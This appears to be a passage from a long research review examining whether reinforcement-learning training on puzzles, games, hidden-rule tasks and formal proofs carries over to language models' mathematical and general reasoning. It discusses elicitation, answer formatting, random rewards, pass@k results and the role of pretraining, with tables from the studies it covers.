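| Enigmata puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which involve working out who is lying, raised the MATH500 score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did (25.7 points). Mathematics training transferred little to the puzzles, raising the score on them from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 98%.

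If Knights and Knaves training taught a general skill of deduction that mathematics also uses, mathematics training should strengthen the same skill and help with the puzzles, but it helped only slightly. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining and very few puzzles of this kind. On this account, reinforcement learning on almost anything elicits mathematical ability the model already has, while solving the puzzles requires something it has to learn from puzzles. This would also explain why four very different kinds of training each added 18 to 26 points on MATH500.

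The asymmetry doesn't prove this, because a skill can transfer in only one direction. Knights and Knaves puzzles train a model to go through every case without losing track, which may help with some mathematics problems, but most mathematics problems give little practice at it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of pretraining from those of shared knowledge or the training algorithm. Still, elicitation is the simpler explanation, and it fits what Xie and colleagues saw at step 10.

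The starting scores show how much answer format can matter. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing at random gives 25%. The model began at about 10%, which means it often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. After training on mathematics or Knights and Knaves, it still scored no higher than 22%. Those gains of 9 and 13 points can't count as evidence of better scientific reasoning when the final scores are worse than guessing. Enigmata training reached 29%, slightly better than guessing. Only training on science, which also used multiple-choice questions, did clearly better.

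The MATH500 figures should be read with similar caution. The four copies started from the same model, yet their first scores range from 36.4% to 41.8%, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The figures also come from training logs, where the mathematics-trained model scored 66.3%, compared with 82.8% in the paper's separate final evaluation. If the way a test is run can shift a score by 16 points, a good part of the 24-point gain attributed to puzzles could come from the model merely learning to cope better with that test.

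### What puzzles add to mathematics training

Developers who want a model to be good at mathematics will train it on mathematics, so they need to know whether adding puzzles helps. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on two subjects, one after the other. Mathematics alone gave 82.8% on MATH500. Knights and Knaves followed by mathematics gave 82.9%, and the reverse order gave 82.2%. Adding Enigmata puzzles lowered the score to 79.7% when they came first and 78.8% when they came last. So puzzle training that raises the MATH500 score by 24 points on its own may add nothing once the model also trains on mathematics. We would expect this if both kinds of training bring out the same existing ability.

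Among the three-subject runs, training on Knights and Knaves, then mathematics, then science was the best order for MATH500. It scored 84.0%, six more correct answers than training on mathematics alone, while the worst order scored 77.0%. Training on all three subjects at once scored 80.4%, below mathematics alone, but gave the best results of the three-subject runs on GPQA and Knights and Knaves.

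Mixing in Enigmata puzzles seems to help little with science. Training on a mixture of mathematics, science and puzzles gave a score of 41.6% on GPQA, less than a point above the 40.8% from training on mathematics and then science, without puzzles. Science alone gave 38.3%. The order of subjects had a much larger effect, as training on science and then mathematics gave only 25.4%, no better than guessing.

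Two larger projects report that puzzles help when mixed with other training data. ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. The first stage trained it to imitate good solutions to a balanced mix of mathematics and puzzles, and the second used reinforcement learning on puzzles and hard competition problems. The model did well on puzzles and kept its mathematical ability. Because both stages included mathematics, we can't tell from its mathematics scores what the puzzles contributed.

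The same project ran a fairer test by adding the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger model with 200 billion parameters. Results improved on the AIME, on a harder set called BeyondAIME, and on GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. ByteDance Seed describes this as a free lunch. Comparing a large training run with and without puzzles is the right way to find out whether a developer should add them, provided that both versions get the same amount of training. Otherwise the improvement might come from the extra training rather than from the puzzles.

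The abstract of *Enigmata* also includes an example of weak transfer to a closely related task. The 32-billion-parameter model, which had trained on ARC puzzles, scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI, the original benchmark of that kind, and 0.6% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI 2.

*SynLogic* (2025) is a similar collection of 35 logic tasks. Its designers used existing models to set a difficulty range for each task. The upper limit was the hardest setting at which either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a problem at least once in ten attempts, and the lower limit was the easiest setting at which ordinary chat models succeeded no more than half the time. *SynLogic* reports that mixing in logic tasks made training on mathematics and code more efficient and improved generalisation in 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Faster learning is a more modest claim than transfer from puzzles alone, but it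 could let a developer reach the same score with less computing.

These reports are hard to reconcile with the zero effect that Yang and colleagues found for Knights and Knaves. Their model may still have had more to learn from its 5,000 mathematics problems, whereas a large laboratory's model may have already worked through most of the good problems available. The earlier experiment by Zeng and colleagues fits this explanation, because the small model that benefited from 400 new environments had stopped improving on its original data. Knights and Knaves may also have had no effect because it is a single puzzle, although the varied Enigmata set did worse when Yang and colleagues combined each with mathematics.

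Faults in the puzzles may be part of the reason. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) lists corrections to the released Enigmata data. The crossword family contained made-up filler letters and was removed. In two other families, the checker accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, so good reasoning that led to a different valid answer was marked wrong. Yang and colleagues drew their puzzles from the same project some months before these corrections, so their results may understate the effect of clean puzzles.

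### Games against an opponent

In a two-player game, the rules supply the reward, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the model plays both sides, its opponent improves as it does, so the difficulty adjusts without a controller. *SPIRAL*, a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, and reported gains of up to 10 points on eight reasoning benchmarks.

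Self-play needs a correction for unequal positions, because the player who moves first usually has an advantage. *SPIRAL* keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for the second. A win by the second player therefore produces a larger update, because it is less expected.

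Even with this correction, a win reinforces everything the model did to reach it. A habit that is useful only in tic-tac-toe, such as taking the centre square, gets as much credit as careful planning. With only three games, a model could improve by collecting such habits. Training on more games should make these habits less useful, because fewer of them work in every game.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models write new games. Each game fills in the gaps of a fixed template, and the template's code determines the rewards, so a badly written game can't corrupt them. A second model writes its own version of the game from the same description, and a program replays the same moves in both versions. If the outcomes ever differ, the team discards the game. The 26 new games and the original three make 29 families, with 336 variants in total.

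With so many variants, each comes up only a few times, and a running average for each would be unreliable. Li and colleagues instead subtract a blend of two estimates:

baseline = (K · y + κ · m) / (K + κ)

y is the average result of the K other plays of the same game in the current batch, m is a prediction based on results from the whole collection, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. With five plays of each variant, K is 4, and the team also sets κ to 4, so the two estimates count equally. If the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win counts as 0.7, before a further adjustment for the position on the board.

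However, self-play is the second stage of training. In the first, the smaller model learns to imitate the reasoning that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes out while playing the games against itself. For comparison, the team trained other copies of the smaller model on an equal amount of text in which Qwen3-32B solves ordinary reasoning problems, including competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

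| Model | Before | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, three SPIRAL games | Imitation, GameSmith games | GameSmith games plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, 17.0 of the 19.4 points come from imitating the larger model and only 2.4 from self-play. Imitation on non-game problems alone would have given 15.3 points, so using games instead adds 1.7. The rest of the gain from imitation comes from learning to reason like a better model. Consistent with this, when the team removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8, far below the untrained model. About 1,000 recorded trajectories were enough for nearly all of the benefit,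 which also suggests that the model picked up a way of working more than new content.

The self-play stage lacks an equivalent control. Li and colleagues say that the annotated non-game data has no further use at that point, but those problems have known answers, so ordinary RLVR could have continued on them. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the last 2.4 points come from playing games or from reinforcement learning in general. On the other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

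Training on games helped more with mathematics. On the five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base went from 32.5% to 45.7% after imitating play on the new games, compared with 40.6% for the non-game problems and 39.6% for the three original games. The lead over the non-game problems is surprising because 43% of that material was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games use arithmetic for scoring, such as remainders and target sums. The games therefore gave practice in calculation, which makes them more similar to mathematics than they seem. On knowledge tests, which include GPQA Diamond, the new games' advantage over non-game material was only 2.2 points.

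These gains are not guaranteed, as training on the three original games slightly lowered Mistral-Nemo's average. Training on non-game problems beat training on the new games by 5.8 points, and the model's GPQA Diamond score fell after training on either set of games. As with Reasoning Gym, Qwen models benefited more than a model from another family, although GLM-4 also gained substantially.

Li and colleagues varied the number of game families while keeping the amount of training text fixed. The average rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23. They repeated this with three random selections of families, which makes it better evidence that variety helps than a single sequence of collections.

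### Rules the model has to discover

In most of the puzzles and games so far, the prompt states the rules, whereas scientists have to work them out. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this on a small scale with a set of puzzles. The model draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When a path breaks a rule, the game rejects the path and highlights the cells where it went wrong, so each failure provides some evidence about the rule.

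Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of these games and tested it on 17 private games with different rules. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. Solving a level in twice as many actions as people needed earns a quarter of the credit, and an unsolved level earns nothing. After training, the score on the first five levels of each game rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100. Across all levels, the model solved 122 out of 1,700, up from 67. Training improved its results on games with unfamiliar rules, but it still performed poorly on them.

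The team then used four outside benchmarks that involve finding hidden rules or testing hypotheses.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Decodes text in invented ciphers | +4.8 |
| WILT | Chooses experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses | +2.3 |
| PhysGym | Finds physical laws through simulated experiments | +3.4 |
| Failing-to-Falsify | Picks tests that could refute its own hypothesis | +6.1 |

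The average gain across the four benchmarks was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2. Individually, only the gains on CipherBank and WILT are clearly above zero. The gain on PhysGym, the closest of the four to science, was 3.4 points, or about three more laws found across 97 problems, and its confidence interval reaches zero. There was no mathematics benchmark.

It isn't clear that the model got better at discovering the rules. Before training, its score on eight of the games rose only from 8.0 to 10.1 when Ning and colleagues gave it the written rules. Anthropic's Opus 5 went from 59.9 to 97.8 with the same help. So the smaller model's main weakness was carrying out a plan, even when it knew the rules, and training may have improved that. Giving extra credit for hypotheses that lasted to the end of a successful game did no better than crediting the whole game equally,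 probably because wrong hypotheses can last that long too.

The external comparison is only between the model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether hiding the puzzles' rules makes a difference. Testing that would require a copy trained for equally long on puzzles with stated rules. The benefit may also depend on starting ability, since Qwen3.5-9B didn't improve at all under the same training. A model that rarely solves a level learns little from a reward for solving levels.

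### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It rejects lucky guesses that would satisfy most puzzle checkers, and a convincing explanation alongside the proof can't make up for a gap in it. Training on formal proofs should therefore be a good way to test whether rewarding sound steps teaches a general habit of careful reasoning.

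There are also reasons to expect less transfer from formal proofs. To write proofs in Lean, a model has to learn the language's commands and the names of thousands of existing theorems, which don't help with an ordinary mathematics answer. A single command can also complete a step that a person would have to argue for at length. A model could get much better at Lean by learning when to use such commands, without reasoning any better in English.

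No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of training on Lean proofs. A fair test would train three identical copies of a model by the same amount, one on Lean proofs, one on ordinary mathematics problems, and one on an unrelated checkable task such as Knights and Knaves puzzles. It would then compare them on mathematics in plain language and on other kinds of reasoning. The unrelated task is needed because Yang and colleagues found that almost any reinforcement learning can raise a mathematics score, so a gain from Lean would be interesting only if it were larger than the gain from that task.

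A model's success at proving theorems in Lean can't replace this test, because the model was trained on the same kind of task. Comparing a specialised prover with a general model wouldn't work either, because developers often build provers from models already trained extensively in ordinary mathematics. Skill in plain-language mathematics may therefore be a cause of success in Lean rather than a result of it.

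Two puzzle experiments come close to testing whether rewarding valid reasoning steps improves performance on other tasks, but neither isolates that effect. Wang and colleagues found that training on formal logic improved results on other reasoning benchmarks, but their model only had to identify which statement follows from a set of facts, and could do so without a valid proof. Wong and colleagues rewarded valid intermediate steps, and their model made no overall gain on the larger mathematics benchmarks. Because they rewarded steps and final answers together, their result doesn't show what checking the steps contributed.

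## What the model carries over from one task to another

When a model trained on puzzles gets better at mathematics, there are three likely reasons. It may have learned to write its answers in a form that the marking program can read. It may have become more likely to use mathematical ability it already had (elicitation). Or it may have learned a habit, such as checking each step, that helps with both puzzles and mathematics.

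The difference matters because some of these benefits carry over to more tasks than others. Learning to format answers gives a model a one-time gain, and elicitation is limited by what the model learned in pretraining. A good reasoning habit could keep helping on problems unlike anything in the training.

### Answer format

Chat models receive each question inside a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's reply. A model fresh from pretraining has had no practice with the template. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that applying it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, sharply lowered the model's score on MATH500. RLVR then raised the score, but mostly just back to what the model had achieved without the template before RLVR. Comparing only the scores with the template would therefore give the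 impression of a large improvement in mathematics.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially shift their starting score.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. This is a demanding test, because worked examples alone closed about half of the gap that He and colleagues found on BBH.

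### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so most of the 29.1-point gain may not have depended on rewarding correct answers. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

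Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of each token, often to within 20% of its old value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one token starts with a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Between the limits, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often. Beyond either limit, clipping cancels the pushes that would move it further out and keeps the ones that bring it back.

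The other token starts with a probability of 0.85, so its limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token can never pass its upper limit and be pushed back down. It can still fall below the lower limit and be pushed up. Over many updates, choices that the model already favoured become even more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, already favoured reasoning by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

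Wu and colleagues think the training mainly brings out memorised answers. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

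To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable. However, the exact answers have long decimals, so the scores give partial credit for close answers rather than measuring accuracy. If the right answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,500 earns 0.495 out of 1. Some of the gain from correct rewards could therefore come from better approximation.

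Memory can't be the whole explanation, because in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a stage that continues pretraining on more carefully chosen, task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and both versions then trained on each set with identical random rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs, with accuracy in percent.

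| Answers written by | Version trained | Before | Mean gain (points) | Best run, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the model. This is good evidence for elicitation. The mean gains are a better guide than the best runs, because picking the best of 16 runs means checking them against the right answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards were meant to exclude.

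Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line. A later mid-training version started at 20.5% accuracy, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the instruction draws out ability the model already has. The instruction also specifies the answer format, so practice with the format could explain some of the gain.

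*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark released before the model.

That warning also applies to the puzzle experiments. Yang and colleagues gained 24 points on MATH500 by training on Knights and Knaves puzzles, about as much as Shao and colleagues gained from random rewards. The models differ, but Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in the Qwen3 family, which Yang and colleagues used. Without a copy of the model trained on random rewards, we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the content of the puzzles.

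### What many attempts show

If RLVR only elicits existing ability, a base model should be able to solve the same problems as its RLVR-trained version, given enough attempts. A team at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR with different numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and eventually overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

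Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%, because the untrained model almost always solves A within 128 attempts and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

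Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K questions that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. The untrained model solved 25 such questions, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning.

Format matters less with many attempts, because even a model that usually formats its answer badly will occasionally format it correctly. Better formatting, like elicitation, should therefore raise pass@1 but not pass@k at large k. A rise at large k is harder to explain by either one. The Tsinghua team found such rises in models trained by *distillation*, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger one.

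The Tsinghua results come from RLVR as people practised it in early 2025, so they don't establish a permanent limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the tasks follow a suitable curriculum.

### What pretraining has to supply

It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught a model a skill when nobody knows exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch, entirely on generated arithmetic stories. A typical story gives some facts about the animals in a zoo and asks for a total. Its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed. In the final tests, a solution counted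 as correct only if every step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses were unlikely to pass.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, just as the Tsinghua team had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems harder than those in pretraining. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations was less effective, presumably because nearly every attempt failed and so received the same reward.

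Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to combine familiar operations into longer solutions, as long as the model sometimes succeeds during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Tsinghua team saw no such gains because it tested mathematics and code, which pretraining had already covered heavily.

Another experiment tested whether a skill carries over from one type of story to another. The pretraining data included type A stories with up to 20 operations, but type B stories with only two. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of A and B stories at every difficulty. When B stories made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model still failed on B. At 1%, it learned to solve B stories with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

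The 1% threshold is still about 100 million tokens out of 10 billion. It probably doesn't apply to larger models with more varied pretraining. Knights and Knaves puzzles must make up far less than 1% of the text on the web, yet models with 4 and 7 billion parameters learned to solve them well. More generally, a model needs to be familiar with the basic operations before reinforcement learning can build on them.

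Mid-training can help supply them. With the same total computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Zhang and colleagues think differences in mid-training may explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning so much better than Llama models, a gap that also appeared on Reasoning Gym.

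They also compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding correct steps as well, which Wong and colleagues hadn't done in their puzzle experiment. Rewarding the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. This shows that checking steps helps with longer problems of the same kind, but the experiment didn't test other subjects.

### Reasoning habits from puzzles alone

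Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, looked for reasoning habits directly. They took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which had learned to follow instructions but had not yet had reinforcement learning, and trained it further on only four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics. In one of these, Bridges, the solver connects islands with the right number of bridges.

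The model could not solve any of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. The team began by training it to imitate correct solutions from a much stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. They then trained one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles and another with an added bonus for unusual solutions. They tested each stage on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, with 32 attempts per problem.

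To see how the reasoning changed, they split each answer into passages of roughly 80 to 250 tokens and sorted them into nine types, which they call *primitives*:

- planning the approach
- setting up notation
- listing cases
- hypothesising, which means making a tentative claim to test
- computing
- checking
- backtracking, which means rejecting a line of reasoning and going back
- summarising
- other text, such as formatting

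Other language models labelled 35,000 passages, and a small model trained on those labels labelled the rest. The table shows the results on OlymMATH-Hard. The last three columns are averages per answer. A chain is an unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking.

| Stage | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Hypothesising | Backtracking | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
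| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23 | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

After imitating puzzle solutions, the model began to test hypotheses and backtrack in mathematics, which it had hardly done before. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the chains of computing and checking about twice as long, but cut hypothesising by about 70% and backtracking by about 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model usually picked the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives rarely increased its reward. The first approach often fails on hard mathematics problems, so losing these habits hurts performance there.

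The bonus was meant to preserve them. For each correct solution, the team took the 100 tokens to which the model from the imitation stage gave the lowest probability, and averaged how unlikely they were. They added 0.1 to the reward for every standard deviation this score was above the mean for correct solutions to the same puzzle, up to 0.2. Solutions below the mean lost reward in the same way, and wrong answers got no bonus.

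One problem asks for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. In one attempt, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning proved that the expression is never below 480, noticed that the conditions for reaching 480 contradicted each other, and answered 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus first assumed that the three numbers were equal, which gave 784. It then found that 784 couldn't be the minimum, dropped the assumption and reached the correct answer of 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

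Unlike earlier puzzle studies, this one added no mathematics to the training, and pass@32 on hard problems still rose. This is evidence against a purely format-based explanation. It is much weaker evidence that the puzzles themselves taught the habits, because the model learned to hypothesise and backtrack by imitating DeepSeek Reasoner. That model's solutions to problems in any other subject might have taught the same habits, just as non-game solutions brought most of the gain in Li and colleagues' game experiment. Imitation also produced most of the improvement on AIME 2025, where pass@32 rose from 34% to 73% after imitation and only to 77% with the bonus.

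The changes during reinforcement learning are easier to attribute to the puzzles, but they are small. Out of 3,200 attempts at OlymMATH-Hard, 86 were correct after imitation, 91 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 104 with the bonus. Pass@32 rose mainly because the correct attempts were spread over more problems. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model trained without it missed, and missed 9 that the other model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

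The link between backtracking and success is also tentative. On those 16 problems, the model trained with the bonus got 24 attempts right, but only 3 of them contained the patterns of hypothesising and backtracking that the team was looking for. Such patterns were still about eight times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones.

The results also call for caution because the team tested only one starting model and one family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another reason is that their count of problems gained and lost between the first and last stages gives a net gain of 24, but a rise from 16% to 36% on 100 problems is a net gain of 20.

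### When a good habit disappears

A model may use a good habit throughout training and abandon it on harder problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a task in which the model sees a function's code and one of its outputs, and has to find inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit in a string with the difference between it and the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work.

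Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions that each allow several solutions, asking for two solutions to outputs of four to six digits. The model can *derive* an answer, for example by working out that two digits must differ by 2, choosing one and calculating the other, or *enumerate* by guessing whole strings and testing each one. On six new functions of the same kind, it scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its answers. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 examples.

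They then made the tests harder. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to give three to six solutions, but it dropped to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. On those functions, the derivation rate fell to 48%. In most failures, the model kept guessing strings until it ran out of tokens. It had scored high in training through sound reasoning, so neither a lack of basic ability nor reward hacking explains the failure.

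As a remedy, Pang and Wang replaced half of the training tasks with functions that have exactly one solution. The new tasks were less like the tests, which ask for several solutions, and weren't clearly harder than the original tasks. The table's figures for functions that change the length are averages over three training runs.

| Training tasks | Accuracy on similar tasks | Accuracy when length changes | Derivation when length changes |
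|---|---|---|---|
| Several solutions | about 91% | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half with one solution | about 91% | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Adding more functions with several solutions didn't have this effect, so variety alone doesn't explain it. The remedy restored derivation almost completely, but the model still got most of the hardest tasks wrong. It had to both choose a good method and carry it out without mistakes. When three quarters of the training tasks had one solution, the model used derivation even more often, but it made more calculation errors and was less accurate than when half did.

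Pang and Wang explain the remedy by measuring, in bits, how much each step narrows the search. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. There are 10,000 four-digit strings, so finding a particular one takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Suppose the function reverses the string and adds 1 to each digit, with 9 becoming 0, and the output is 4207. Subtracting 1 from the 4 shows that the last digit of the input is 3. This cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 1,000, which provides log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Doing the same for the other three digits gives the input, 6913. A wrong guess at the whole string rules out only one possibility in 10,000, which provides about 0.00014 bits.

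If 100 of the 10,000 strings were valid, guessing would take about 100 tries on average. With only one valid string, it takes about 5,000. A model that guesses can therefore earn some reward on tasks with many solutions but almost none on tasks with one, where derivation has a much clearer advantage. This advantage grows with the length of the string, because each extra digit adds one step to the derivation but multiplies the number of possible guesses by ten.

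The checker doesn't receive these steps, but Pang and Wang prove that GRPO should still favour derivation. With large groups of answers, its average update credits each token by how much it changes the chance of success. The proof leaves out clipping, which Shao and colleagues consider important. Pang and Wang also tested the idea by shortening the maximum response and, separately, restricting which digits could appear in the answer. Both changes made guessing less effective and led the model to derive answers more often, although accuracy didn't always improve.

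They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on tasks with several solutions, and 39.8% after training on the mixture. The mixture's 4.7-point gain depends heavily on three tests with only 30 or 40 questions each, and falls to about 1.8 points if every question counts equally. The results on string functions are much stronger evidence, though they come mainly from one base model.

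### Testing a claim of transfer

Elicitation is the best supported of the three explanations for gains on well-known mathematics benchmarks, but the template results show that the effects of format can look like elicitation. Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend an ability. They used a very small model and tested it on longer problems of a familiar kind. In the study by Maniparambil and colleagues, reasoning habits seem to carry over from puzzles to mathematics, but the study doesn't show that puzzles teach these habits better than other material does. Pang and Wang show that the training tasks can determine whether a model keeps a habit on harder problems.

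A convincing claim that puzzles teach a model to reason about something else would therefore need several controls.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Test the untrained model with its best prompt, including worked examples | Gains from format alone |
| Train a copy with random rewards | Gains that don't depend on right answers |
| Train a copy for equally long on another subject | Gains that any similar training would bring |
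| Imitate the same teacher's solutions in another subject | Habits that come from the teacher rather than the puzzles |
| Use problems newer than the model | Memorised answers |
| Repeat the experiment with other model families and random seeds | Peculiarities of one model or a lucky run |
| Report both pass@1 and pass@k | Mistaking more reliable answers for new ability |
| Read the reasoning on harder problems | Habits that disappear outside the training range |

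None of these studies uses all eight. For the puzzle-only result on OlymMATH-Hard, the most useful addition would be to train a copy of OLMo3-7B to imitate DeepSeek Reasoner's solutions in a subject other than puzzles or mathematics, then give it the same amount of reinforcement learning in that subject. If its pass@32 also rose from 16% to about 36%, the gain would not be specific to puzzles.

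## Abstract data in pretraining

The training described so far starts with a model already pretrained on language, and much of the gain seems to come from eliciting abilities the model already has. Generated data can also be used earlier. In *pre-pretraining*, or *procedural pretraining*, researchers briefly train a network on sequences of meaningless symbols that follow strict rules before pretraining it on language. This needs no reward or checker, because the network learns to predict the next symbol, as it later does with text. Most of the resulting weights then replace random numbers as the starting point for ordinary pretraining.

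Pretraining on abstract data is older than chat models. In 2021, *LIME*, by Yuhuai Wu and colleagues, used synthetic symbol tasks to prepare models for formal mathematics. *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, by Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), applied the approach to English text. After brief training on bracket sequences, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss (prediction error) as a model trained only on text. In smaller models, random strings made later learning worse, so the benefit depends on structure in the data. Too much training on brackets was also harmful.

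### Brackets and cellular automata

In a nested bracket sequence such as ([{}]), every bracket must close before the one around it does. After "([{", the only closing bracket allowed is "}", and after that it is "]". To predict closing brackets, the model has to track which brackets are open and in what order, however many symbols come in between. In a *shuffled* version, pairs can cross, as in ([{])}, so the model only has to track how many brackets of each type are open.

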